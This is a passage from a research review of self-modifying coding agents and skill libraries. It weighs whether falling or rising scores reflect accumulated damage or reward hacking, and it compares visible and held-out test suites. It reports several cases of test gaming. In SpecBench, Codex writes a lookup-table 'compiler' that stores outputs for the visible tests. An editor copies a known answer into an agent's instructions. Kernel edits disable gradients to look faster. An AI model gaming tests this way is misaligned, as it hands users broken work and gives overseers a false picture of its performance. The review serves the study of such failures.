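- In 12 percent, it finished without an answer line.

More than half of the broken answers therefore failed on length or format. The likely reason is that most revisions changed or dropped the line in the clean instructions that asked for short reasoning and a final answer line. Of the 27 revisions, the 18 that reworded or dropped this line lost 26.0 points on average, while the nine that kept it lost 4.9.

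To find out how much of the loss came from the scoring, He let the agent continue each cut-off answer for up to 512 more tokens. This reduced the mean loss from 19.0 to 14.7 points, and also accepting answers in other formats reduced it to 9.8. About half of the measured loss came from the length limit and the strict answer format.

Solving a problem but writing the answer between the wrong tags is close to the opposite of reward hacking, because the agent's proxy score is below its true ability and its proxy gap is therefore negative. Whether such format failures count as objective degradation again depends on the agent's purpose. A wrongly tagged answer is a real failure if another program has to read it, but it may not matter if a person does.

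A held-out test scored by the same strict program would have shown much the same loss. Reading a sample of the broken answers, or scoring them a second way, distinguished a loss of ability from a loss of the required answer format.

In the second study, He put the answer instruction outside the text that the editor could change. Revising the clean instructions then lowered Qwen3-4B's score on unseen questions by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. This fits the idea that the editable answer line caused most of the original loss, but the two studies also differed in their questions, instruction layout and the model's numerical precision.

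The answer line doesn't explain the whole difference between the clean and faulty instructions either. Among revisions that kept the line, revisions of the clean version still lost 4.9 points on average, while revisions of the faulty version gained 6.4. The faulty version had something specific for the editor to remove. But the editor chose whether to keep the line, so revisions that kept it may have been more careful in other ways.

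### Why a known fault can survive revision

The editor dealt with the two harmful rules very differently. In five of the six cases where it saw a failure caused by rounding, it concluded that the agent had rounded when it shouldn't have. It restricted the rule, and the failures largely went away.

The editor saw a failure caused by the number-words rule 12 times and never fixed the rule. The agent had answered "five", as its instructions required, when the correct answer was "5". In six of these cases, the editor attributed the failure to the agent not following the rule. Two of the 12 revisions stated the rule more firmly. The prompt had told the editor to preserve the rules on answer format, which might have protected this one, so a repeat test included a prompt that allowed changes to them. Only one of 11 revisions fixed the rule under the new prompt, compared with none of 11 under the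 original.

A lineage can therefore keep a harmful edit even when its editor sees the consequences, because the editor may misread them. Here the rule lowered the score and there was no selection, but an outside observer who saw the rule persist through many revisions might think selection was preserving an exploit.

In one case out of 27, the revision came closer to gaming the test. The editor copied "Answer: 11" from the example into the agent's general instructions, despite being told not to mention the specific problem or its answer. This had little effect on He's estimate of how well revisions corrected the agent's answers to the questions that prompted them.

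### Damage in libraries of skills

Some agents keep their weights fixed and save what they learn as skills, which are written procedures they consult on later tasks. The skill library changes over time and can pass damage from one task to the next.

In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrites expert-written skills without any feedback on how well they work. Performance declines round after round. Because no score guides the rewrites, the decline can't result from the model learning to exploit one.

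The paper also traces what the skills lost. Its researchers had the model write skills from the topic alone, to sample what it would produce without an expert. Rewriting made the expert skills more like these samples, and the content the model would not have written by itself disappeared first. On SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills, restoring that content recovered most of the lost pass rate, and about twice as much as restoring the other lost content. Restoring everything did about as well as restoring only what the model would not have written. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between lost text and lost performance, because the researchers reversed the suspected cause and much of the effect went away.

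A library can also lose useful skills through lack of space, even when no individual skill is bad. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) tested an agent on mathematics problems with a library of limited size that deleted its least-used skills when full. As the kind of problem changed, new skills displaced older ones that were still useful, and the agent relied less and less on what it had learned from earlier kinds. A version that merged related skills and protected useful ones continued to use much more of that earlier learning.

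*SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build skills over a series of tasks, reports that incorrect early skills can keep harming performance on later tasks. *EvoGuard* (2026) finds that an agent that updates its skill after every task can get worse if it adopts every new version. Shang, Xu and colleagues, in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), call the problem "skill contamination" and propose screening skills before the agent adds them to its library.

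Deleting a bad skill may not undo its effects, since the agent may have written later skills while relying on it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, measure the contribution of a skill k by removing it:

contribution of k = G(K) − G(K without k)

Here K is the whole library and G is the agent's average performance with a given library. A negative value means the agent does better without the skill. The survey stresses that this value depends on which other skills are in the library.

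Suppose an agent solves 50 percent of its tasks. It then acquires a bad skill, A, and later another skill, B, that repeats A's mistake. It solves 44 percent with A alone, 46 percent with B alone, and 43 percent with both. Once it has both, removing only A recovers 3 of the 7 lost points, and removing only B recovers 1. Removing both recovers all 7, so testing skills one at a time would understate the harm. Partial recovery after deleting the original fault is therefore compatible with accumulated damage and is no reason to suspect that an exploit accounts for the remaining loss.

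Giving an agent more skills or memories does not guarantee better work, even if each one is accurate. Zhou and colleagues describe CTIM-Rover, which added memories of earlier tasks to an existing coding agent. CTIM-Rover did no better than the original agent, and its developers suspected that irrelevant memories had distracted it.

### From toy models to large systems

The mutation rates in Hintze's experiments have little bearing on large models. His network had memorized one program, most of which had to be exactly right, and the changes to its weights were random. Training moves a large model's weights in a chosen direction, and ordinary copying of the weight file doesn't change them. Even for small networks, Hintze tried only four mutation rates and a few variations in design, and he left open whether a better design could avoid both meltdown and freezing.

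Hintze also ran one experiment on a real pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The model was fine-tuned to write a program that trains a successor, and it then taught a new network of the same design using text it generated. After two billion tokens of teaching, the child could reproduce the program well enough for most of its own offspring programs to work, but it recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven standard benchmarks. This loss came from incomplete teaching, not mutation, and Hintze measured only one generation. Still, as in the tiny models, the ability to copy survived much better than the knowledge.

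The child also kept more of the facts that its parent predicted with the most confidence, and matched its parent less well on text unlike the parent's own output. When a model rewrote expert skills, the least expected content disappeared first. Transmission through weights and transmission through text therefore both lost the content to which the model assigned the lowest probability. This pattern is more likely to hold in larger systems than any particular rate of decline, though neither experiment tested it in a long lineage of large models.

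The 19-point loss in He's experiment is also a poor guide to the size of the damage elsewhere. A four-billion-parameter model was editing itself, and a stronger editor might have kept the answer line. In the DGM's logs, where larger models made the edits, He found average changes of about one point or less per edit on SWE-bench. Results varied even between small models of similar size. Restricting an edit to one part of the instructions slightly reduced the number of broken answers for Qwen3-4B but increased it for Phi-4-mini.

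Except for Hintze's two populations, which had different rules for choosing parents, these experiments don't compare damage with exploitation under matched conditions. They show that damage alone can produce falling viability, faults hidden by a perfect score, and harmful rules that survive revision, but not how often a lineage with those signs is also exploiting its scorer. A direct test would start two lineages from the same agent, plant a harmful edit in one and a flaw in the scorer of the other, and ask investigators who don't know which is which to tell them apart.

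## What the logs of self-modifying coding agents show

In a real lineage, nobody has planted a fault, so developers must infer the cause of a decline from the run's records. The DGM's public logs are detailed enough to try this. They list each agent's parent, the failure or goal that prompted the edit, the text of the proposed improvement, and the benchmark tasks the agent solved. Developers can use them to compare each child with its parent task by task, count the edits that produced no working agent, and trace gains and losses across generations.

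The usual summary of a run is a graph of the best score so far, which shows none of this. An archive never discards its best agent, so the graph cannot fall even if every later agent is worse.

### Runs without an archive or with a fixed editor

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with one part changed. In the fixed-editor version, the initial agent edits all of its descendants, so an agent's improvements never help with later edits. In the no-archive version, each edit starts from the latest agent that still works.

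| Version | Best score, SWE-bench | Best score, Polyglot | Edits that gave a working agent, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed editor | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Another version kept the archive but always edited the highest-scoring agent. It reached 39.7 percent on SWE-bench and 30.0 percent on Polyglot.

The no-archive run comes closest to measuring the effect of edits without selection on the score, because every working child replaced its parent, even if it scored lower. Geneticists study harmful mutations in a similar way, by breeding lines in which selection can hardly act. If the typical edit did net harm, the score should have fallen over a long chain of edits. The run started at 20 percent, and the 25 edits that He could compare changed the score by an average of +0.1 points each. The total gain of about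 2.5 points is smaller than the noise in a single comparison between parent and child.

About 25 working edits in a row therefore did no visible net harm. Some damage could still have gone undetected, because an agent that solves only about 12 of 60 tasks has little room to get worse, and the benchmark tests only some of its abilities. The rule also removed any edit that destroyed the agent's ability to edit code.

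### Whether edits repaired the failures that prompted them

He's test of the DGM's edits relies on the program randomly picking the failed task that prompts each edit. Suppose a parent failed 20 tasks and its child solves three of them. If the choice of task made no difference, the chosen task had a 3 in 20 chance of being among the three solved. Adding up these chances over the 145 edits gives 16.4 expected repairs of the chosen task, and the actual number was 12.

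Child agents solved 8.3 percent of the tasks that had prompted their edits and 11.6 percent of their parents' other failures. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points. The test would have detected a true advantage of 8 points an estimated 89 percent of the time.

This result is less surprising because the DGM's proposals are general by design and the coding agent that implements them never sees the failure that prompted them. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

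The analysis by He tested whether feedback guides the edits, but the result also bears on reward hacking. The reasoning model reads the hidden tests, so it could easily exploit them by hard-coding an answer to the chosen task. Such edits would repair that task far more often than the parent's other failures. In the full SWE-bench run, none of the 23 edits that He could check repaired the chosen task, though chance predicted 2.8 repairs. This kind of hard-coding can't have been common in that run, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found when they read the logs.

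The test would miss an edit that exploited the scorer on every task, because that edit would appear to repair all failures equally and give the chosen task no advantage. He notes that an honest edit that removed a cause shared by every failure would also give the chosen task no advantage.

Overfitting can go undetected in a similar way. He found no sign that edits helped more on tasks that shared the chosen task's software project or programming language than on other tasks. But an edit that helped with both projects in the 60 visible SWE-bench tasks, and with no others, would also pass this check.

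### Counting repairs and breakages

After a typical edit in the full SWE-bench run, about seven tasks went from failing to passing and about six went from passing to failing. Some of these changes were noise. The upper estimate of the noise from He is 3.3 points, or about two of the 58 tasks. If tasks change independently, about four random changes would typically produce a net variation of that size, so perhaps a third of the 13 changes had nothing to do with the edit.

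The average effect of an edit in that run fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations. This could be a sign of damage, if edits to a cluttered code base went wrong more often. It could also happen with no change in the quality of the edits. Suppose every edit repairs 20 percent of the tasks that the parent failed and breaks 20 percent of those it solved. With 60 tasks, the result depends on the parent:

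| Parent's score | Tasks repaired | Tasks broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6 | 2.4 | +7.2 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 7.2 | −2.4 |

The same edits can help a weak agent and hurt a strong one, because the strong agent has fewer faults to repair and more working behavior to lose. The theoretical model in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, in which an edit may correct a faulty part of an agent or corrupt a sound one, implies the same result. Developers who suspect damage should therefore track the share of solved tasks that each edit breaks, rather than the number it breaks or the net change in score.

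An exploit, meaning an edit that makes the agent pass tests without doing the work, should repair many tasks and break few that the agent already passed. Seven repairs against six breakages does not fit that pattern. But a legitimate fix to a badly broken tool could also repair many tasks and break few, so a lopsided count is a reason to read the edit but does not prove that it is an exploit.

Losses also accompany gains in systems other than the DGM. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 evolved agents with the agents they started from on either 97 banking tasks or 89 coding tasks, running each task eight times. The evolved agents came from four methods of evolving scaffolds, each applied to two scaffolds. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that its starting agent had failed in all eight runs, but failed in all eight runs on others that its starting agent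 had solved at least once. One banking agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10, while its average success rate rose by 5.2 points.

Part of this turnover would appear even if the agent's code never changed. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 57 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. If two identical agents each had eight tries at such a task, almost half the time one would solve it and the other would not.

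The paper's close reading of 22 cases with large changes is better evidence of real losses. Where the main difference was in keeping files intact and doing steps in the right order, the evolved agent did better in seven cases and worse in one. Where the main difference was in matching exact details, such as dates or product conditions, it did better in one case and worse in four. The researchers chose the 22 cases because the changes were large, so the cases don't show how common such losses are.

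### Edits that interfere with each other

Damage can also come from edits that are each useful alone. To look for this, Wang, Wang and colleagues took two groups of changes from each of eight evolved agents and tested each group separately in the starting agent. In one banking case, the starting agent had an average success rate of 27.4 percent. One group of changes raised it to 34.4 percent and the other to 32.0 percent, but the evolved agent with both reached only 32.6 percent.

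The gains overlapped, since the two groups improved the score by 7.0 and 4.6 points separately but by 5.2 together. The evidence that one group harmed the other is weaker, because the evolved agent scored 1.8 points below the better group alone, and with eight runs of each task a difference of that size could easily be chance.

In a coding case, by contrast, the starting agent averaged 69.9 percent, each group of edits alone lowered the score slightly, and the complete agent with both groups reached 72.6 percent. Six of the eight agents scored higher with both groups than with either one alone. Testing edits separately can therefore make a sound agent look damaged, or miss a conflict between two good edits. An exploit could likewise depend on two edits that each look harmless, for example if one finds the test files and the other uses their contents.

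### Losses that children inherit and losses that reverse

Harm can build up only if children inherit it. In the full DGM run on SWE-bench, He found that most of a measured difference between parents passed on to their children. The slope between parents' scores and children's scores was 0.65, so if one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher on average.

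A slope near zero would have suggested that the differences between agents were mostly noise, since a child doesn't inherit the luck in its parent's score. A high slope doesn't distinguish damage from exploitation, because children inherit exploits just as they inherit broken tools. A slope for whole scores also doesn't show that particular losses last. To establish that, developers would have to check whether an agent's descendants keep failing the tasks that it lost.

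At rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, an ancestor of the final best agent scored below its parent, but its lineage later outscored every earlier agent. A single drop in score from parent to child is therefore poor evidence that a lineage is deteriorating.

Deleted code also often reappears. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) studied 121 runs in which language models evolved programs for mathematical problems and programming contests. The programs did not edit themselves, but the search resembled the DGM's. In the median run, about 30 percent of added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, typically about five iterations earlier.

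Muller's ratchet depends on errors that rarely reverse. In code, a later edit can add back a deleted line, which is a reason to doubt that errors accumulate as steadily there as in a genome. But the restored line may bring back a bug as easily as a useful feature, and it might also bring back an exploit that an earlier edit happened to remove.

Pelleriti and colleagues also found that lines of descent were short. Each run had 100 iterations, but the best program was typically only four edits from the starting program in the programming contests and six in mathematics. Damage accumulates along a line of descent, so it can have very little chance to build up even in a long run. The no-archive DGM run had about 25 working edits in a row, which makes it more informative about slow damage than many runs with more iterations.

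### How edits with no average benefit can raise the score

The best score in the full DGM run rose by 30 points, but the average edit had little effect. The researcher He compared the scores of parent and child agents on the SWE-bench tasks they had in common, then simulated each run 2,000 times with edits whose true average effect was zero to see how much selection alone could raise scores.

| Version | Edits compared | Average change (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Best score in simulations: median and 5–95% range | Actual best score |
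|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 39 | +1.1 | 7.2 | 51% (37–65) | 50% |
| Fixed editor | 24 | −0.7 | 6.9 | 44% (31–59) | 39% |
| No archive | 25 | +0.1 | 3.3 | 24% (23–27) | 23% |

With the fixed editor, edits lowered the score slightly on average, but the best score almost doubled from a starting 20 percent. None of the three average changes is clearly different from zero, because there were few edits and their effects varied widely.

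Selection can raise a lineage's score even when the average edit changes nothing. Suppose each edit is equally likely to add or subtract 6 points, and children inherit the result. A parent that scores 20 percent will have about as many children at 26 as at 14. If selection favors those at 26, their children will score 32 or 20. Five upward steps take the lineage to 50 percent. In the full DGM run, He estimates that the edits' effects had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points after removing noise, so a rise of 30 points needs fewer than five steps of that size.

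When edits are not selected by score, increases and decreases in the score cancel out, as they appear to have done in the no-archive run. By one estimate, that run would probably have passed its actual best of 23.3 percent if unselected edits had truly gained more than about half a percentage point each.

The simulations show that selection among edits with no average benefit is enough to produce these curves. They don't prove that it did, because their values for spread, noise and viability come from the same runs. The full DGM beat the fixed-editor version by 11 points on SWE-bench, but the two versions' ranges are wide and overlap so much that single runs could differ by that much by chance. On Polyglot, the DGM's results were steadier, averaging 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs.

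A rising best score is therefore weak evidence that a lineage's edits are safe. In the Price equation, the selection term can be large and positive while the transmission term is close to zero or negative. Exploits make the curve even harder to interpret, because they can also raise an edit's score by 6 points.

### Viability and who does the editing

Viability, the share of attempts that produced a working agent, changed in opposite directions in two of the SWE-bench runs. With the fixed editor, it fell from 42 percent in the first half of the run to 23 percent in the second. When agents edited themselves, it rose from 43 to 55 percent.

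He also fitted a statistical model to 322 attempts from both benchmarks. With the fixed editor, a parent that scored 10 points higher had about 60 percent lower odds of producing a working child. With self-editing, the same 10-point difference raised the odds by about a third. Better agents' edits did not raise the score by more, so self-editing seems to help by producing more working candidates to select from.

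The fixed-editor run reached its best scores despite falling viability, so a fall in viability does not necessarily mean that a meltdown is approaching. A plausible explanation for the fall is that the initial agent, which could only overwrite whole files, had to edit code that was less and less like its own, though the code itself may have been undamaged. Having a different editor modify the same agent would help to test this. If a more capable editor can change the code without breaking it, the original editor was the problem. If every editor fails, damage to the code is more likely.

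Viability also gives some indirect evidence about exploitation when agents edit themselves, because editing one's own code is a real programming task that the benchmark's tests don't score. A lineage that learned only to exploit those tests would not be expected to get better at it. The rise in viability from 43 to 55 percent is therefore weak evidence that some of the DGM's improvement was real, although a better file-editing tool alone might explain the rise. If a self-editing lineage's viability fell while its visible score rose, the cause could be either damage to the editing tools or an exploit that had replaced real skill.

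Studying only the agents that work can hide the harm an edit does. When the DGM assigned the goal of staying within the language model's context limit, every working child with enough test results hit the limit less often than its parent. But only 18 percent of attempts with that goal produced a working child with enough test results, compared with 40 percent of attempts at other edits. Across all attempts, those with the goal were about 3 percentage points more likely to produce a working child that hit the limit less often than its parent, a difference well within chance.

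### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, define an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" as the expected performance of the best agent that the search will eventually find among that agent and its descendants. A clade is an ancestor together with everything descended from it. Since nobody can observe this value during a run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from results so far:

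estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 20 and 16. Agent B passes 24, and its children pass 27 and 30. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives an estimate of 66/180, or 37 percent, for A and 81/180, or 45 percent, for B. HGM would be more likely to pick B as the next parent, while a search that ranks agents by their own scores would rank A higher.

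In the paper's experiments, this estimate correlated with long-term improvement at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks. The measures that two earlier methods, including the DGM, used to choose parents correlated with it at between 0.27 and 0.44.

In a related experiment, *Beneath the Surface* measured the average improvement from three edits made to each evolved agent by the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent did not improve the most in any of the four groups tested. The usual rules for choosing a parent picked the agent with the most room for improvement less often than chance on the banking tasks, but more than twice as often as chance on the coding tasks. High scorers are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they have fewer failures left to repair.

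A high-scoring agent whose descendants do badly is the useful case for diagnosis. Either the winner's curse or hidden damage to the agent's self-editing tools can produce this pattern. Counting successful descendants would have exposed the mutant that ended Hintze's population under the flawed scorer after only one generation.

This measure would usually fail to detect exploitation. Children that inherit an exploit also inherit its high score, so the whole clade looks productive and the HGM would draw more parents from it. The theory behind the HGM defines an agent's usefulness as its performance on the evaluation tasks, so it offers no protection when agents can exploit those tasks.

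### Few measures of true performance

Nearly all the scores in the DGM's logs come from tasks that also guided the search. Edits that break working behavior leave traces in those scores, but a successful exploit looks like an improvement. The DGM's reported case of objective hacking arose in an experiment on faked tool use, outside the six runs that He analyzed.

Edits with goals set by the designers give a mild example of a measure improving without the result it stood for. Among working child agents with enough test results, the rate of empty submissions fell from parent to child by 10.3 percentage points after edits meant to end them, and by 1.7 points after other edits. But edits with designer-set goals of all kinds raised the score by only 0.34 points on average, almost the same as edits prompted by a failed task.

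The main exceptions are the tests in which Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent from each benchmark on the other one. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, compared with 14.2 percent for the initial agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench, up from 20.0 percent. Exploits specific to one benchmark's tests would not explain these gains. But the researchers tested only the final best agents, so the results don't cover other branches or any losses earlier in the runs.

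Researchers can fill this gap after a run has ended if the code was saved. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the successive best programs from 30 combinations of run and contest problem on the contests' private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, the OpenEvolve system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

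## Comparing visible scores with held-out scores

Pelleriti and colleagues could rescore old programs because the programming contests had private tests. Other researchers plan this comparison before a run begins by preparing two test suites for the same task. The agent can run the visible suite any number of times, while the researchers hold back the other suite until the end and then use it to measure the proxy gap.

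In most experiments of this kind, an agent repeatedly edits a program but does not change itself. Selecting on a visible score can mislead in the same way whether the candidates are programs or agents, so these experiments help show what a gap between visible and held-out scores means. They can't show whether an agent has damaged its own ability to make edits.

### What makes a held-out suite fair

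The simplest method is to split one test suite at random into visible and hidden cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) took 154 hard problems from programming contests and hid 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten. A program that only stores the answers to the visible cases will probably fail the hidden ones, while one written to solve the problem should do about equally well on both.

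*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding comparison. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must write a complete piece of software, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system core (about 110,000). The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite in which each test checks one feature. The held-out tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a single held-out query may require all three.

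Such a suite would be unfair if it required something the agent could not have known about or that no program could do. Zhao and colleagues therefore add no requirements beyond the specification, where the agent can read that the features will have to work together. For each task, they also supply a reference program that passes every test in both suites.

They conclude that an agent that did the task properly would pass both suites, and they call the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap". But held-out tests can be fair and still be harder than the visible ones. Suppose a database has four features, each of which passes its visible tests, and each of the six pairs of features independently works together with a probability of 95 percent. A held-out test that uses all four features then passes with a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. The gap is 26 points, even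 though the agent hasn't exploited anything. Splitting one set of tests at random into visible and held-out suites avoids this problem, but it can't reveal that features fail in combination unless some of the original tests combine them.

The held-out tests must also exclude any cases the developers used for tuning. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted the prompt of a judge, a language model that grades other agents' work, until it agreed with human labels on 80 percent of a subset of 15 software directories. On the full suite of 54 repositories, it agreed on 51.9 percent.

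Those percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the 15 were among the 54 and their results did not change, the judge agreed with people on only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. The gap would then be 39 points, 11 more than the original percentages show. The gap came from overfitting the prompt to a small sample, not from an exploit.

### Kernels that are fast only on their own

In an earlier 2026 workshop paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao and three colleagues at Weco AI studied long searches using two measures of success. Three language models each edited existing programs over 100 steps, and a search procedure used the visible score to choose which versions to develop further.

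The programs came from two benchmarks. KernelBench supplied 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speedup when it ran alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used it. ALE-Bench supplied ten contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing, with the visible score based on a limited set of test instances and the private score on the full hidden set.

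An optimization counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score without improving the private one. By this rule, 73.8 percent of the KernelBench optimizations and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench optimizations were hacks. These rates cover five versions of the search, four of which included a form of self-critique.

In the version without self-critique, GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate of the three models on KernelBench (70.5 percent) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7 percent). Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on KernelBench (84.0 percent) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3 percent). The ALE-Bench figures are uncertain because they come from only ten problems, but a model's rate on one benchmark seems to be a poor predictor of its rate on the other.

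The counting rule uses only the scores, so it can't separate an exploit from an honest improvement that didn't carry over. As an example of an exploit, the team describes an edit that turns off gradients, which a network needs to learn. The edit may make a kernel faster on its own but useless in training. An honest speedup can also disappear in the private score. Suppose an operation takes 2 percent of the training time and an edit makes it 1.5 times as fast. The whole run then becomes only about 0.7 percent faster. If the measurement has a standard error of 1 percentage point, the private score will show no gain about one time in four, and the rule will count a sound kernel as a hack.

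For ALE-Bench, the researchers describe reward hacking as overfitting to the visible instances, so the 46.8 percent is best read as a rate of overfitting, which may or may not have involved exploits.

On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real gain widened as the search continued, from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The team suggests that early steps find most of the real improvements, and that later steps increasingly select programs that exploit the visible score.

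Overfitting and the winner's curse would also produce a rise. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) calls this effect the "overfitting tax". Accumulated damage would fit too, if it affected features that a kernel needs in training but that the visible test never uses. The two percentages are shares of tasks, so they don't show whether a typical kernel's performance in training fell during the search or never improved.

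### Gaps that grow with the size of the program

For SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues tested the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, running OpenCode with several different models. All of them could reach nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely.

The gaps were larger for longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

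Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of possible interactions between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. In the database example, doubling the features from four to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28. If each pair still has a 95 percent chance of working, a test that uses all eight features passes only 24 percent of the time. The gap grows from 26 points to 76, although the quality of the code hasn't changed and there is no exploit.

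Weaker models, as ranked by MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also had larger gaps. They did about as well as stronger models on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out tests. Limited ability could explain this, because making many features work together takes skill. Exploitation could also explain it, because a model that can't do a task has more to gain from a way around it.

*EvilGenie*, by Gabor and colleagues, also found less reward hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models. They warn that the benchmark's difficulty was fixed, so the hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

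Longer searches did not reliably close the SpecBench gaps, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. The choice of search method had a less consistent effect. Linear repeatedly edits a single program and returns the last version, whatever its score, while AIDE and Autoresearch use the visible score to decide which version to build on or keep. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three methods, so choosing versions by visible score can't have been the main source of its gaps, although the agent itself was still working to pass the visible tests.

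### A stored-answer compiler and some unfinished programs

The clearest exploit in SpecBench occurred when Codex was asked to write a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and recorded what each one printed. It then wrote a "compiler" that stored these outputs in a 2,900-line table. For each program it was given, this compiler computed a short code from the program's text, looked the code up in the table, and produced an executable that printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

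Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The AIDE search selected the table over the compiler because the table's visible score was higher. In a lineage of agents, selecting this way would make the selection term negative in the Price equation for true performance.

Zhao and colleagues classified the agents' programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the features worked separately but not together, or the program failed on unusual cases. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not recognize columns that came from joining two tables. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones.

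| Program | Visible score | Held-out score | Gap (points) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-answer C compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 | Works only on the visible test programs |
| Database written by an agent | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features fail in combination |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Accepts invalid programs |
| Earlier C compiler by Codex | 53% | 43% | 10 | Fails many tests of both kinds |

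The researchers write that the agent that built the database was not deliberately hacking, although the database's 65-point gap counts as reward hacking under their definition. If reward hacking requires exploiting a flaw in the scorer, the database is better described as unfinished. The visible tests gave the agent no reason to finish it, which is a weakness of the tests even if the agent never set out to exploit it.

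Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, using the GCC torture tests, and the compiler was never optimized on SpecBench. Its 14.5-point gap between visible and held-out scores therefore can't have come from exploiting SpecBench's visible tests. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The torture tests check only whether a compiler handles valid programs correctly.

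The held-out score for this compiler is also too high, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the torture suite, which Claude's C Compiler passes in full. If it passed all 150 here, it passed only about 99 of the other 149, or 66 percent, and its gap on tests that were new to it was about 31 points. The same tests were properly held out for Codex, so whether a test is held out depends on the history of the program or agent being tested.

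Random splits produce false alarms too. In *EvilGenie*, three commercial coding agents wrote 14 programs between them that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. People then reviewed the programs:

- Seven were reward hacks, such as programs with stored answers.
- Three relied on a heuristic that worked for many inputs but did not solve the general problem.
- Four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case.

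Five of the seven hacks were on problems with faulty tests, such as tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. On the well-posed problems, two of the nine programs with this pattern were hacks. Each of the four honest programs failed only one hidden test, so the number of failures helps a little in telling hacks from honest programs.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, draws the same distinction between a symptom and its cause. It treats the four forms of Goodhart's law as possible explanations for a mismatch between a score and its target, and requires evidence of the specific mechanism behind each explanation.

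A third suite could provide some of that evidence. It would contain new tests of single features, written in the same way as the visible ones. The gap then splits into two parts:

visible − held-out = (visible − new single-feature) + (new single-feature − held-out)

The stored-answer compiler should fail the new single-feature tests, so its gap would be almost entirely in the first part. The database should pass most of them, which would put its gap in the second part. A large first part could still come from either an exploit or overfitting, and someone would have to read the code to find out which.

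### A lineage selected on scores its agents never saw

Weco AI also applied the comparison to a lineage of agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites a research agent, which in turn improves other programs by trial and error. In the main run, a human-designed agent made all the rewrites, so this lineage resembles the fixed-editor version of the DGM.

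Each rewritten agent works on a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent scaffold design, with the same budget as its predecessors. It sees a public score for each solution it tries, then submits one solution per task, which AIDE² grades on private data. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if its average private grade is higher.

The private grade is a held-out score for the solutions but a proxy score for the lineage, because AIDE² uses it to choose which agents continue. The agent that writes the edits also reads the earlier grades. Over eight days, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that this rise alone can't show that the agents had improved more generally, so they tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in selection. In the table, higher scores are better and the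 ± figures are standard errors.

| Benchmark and measure | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-designed agent |
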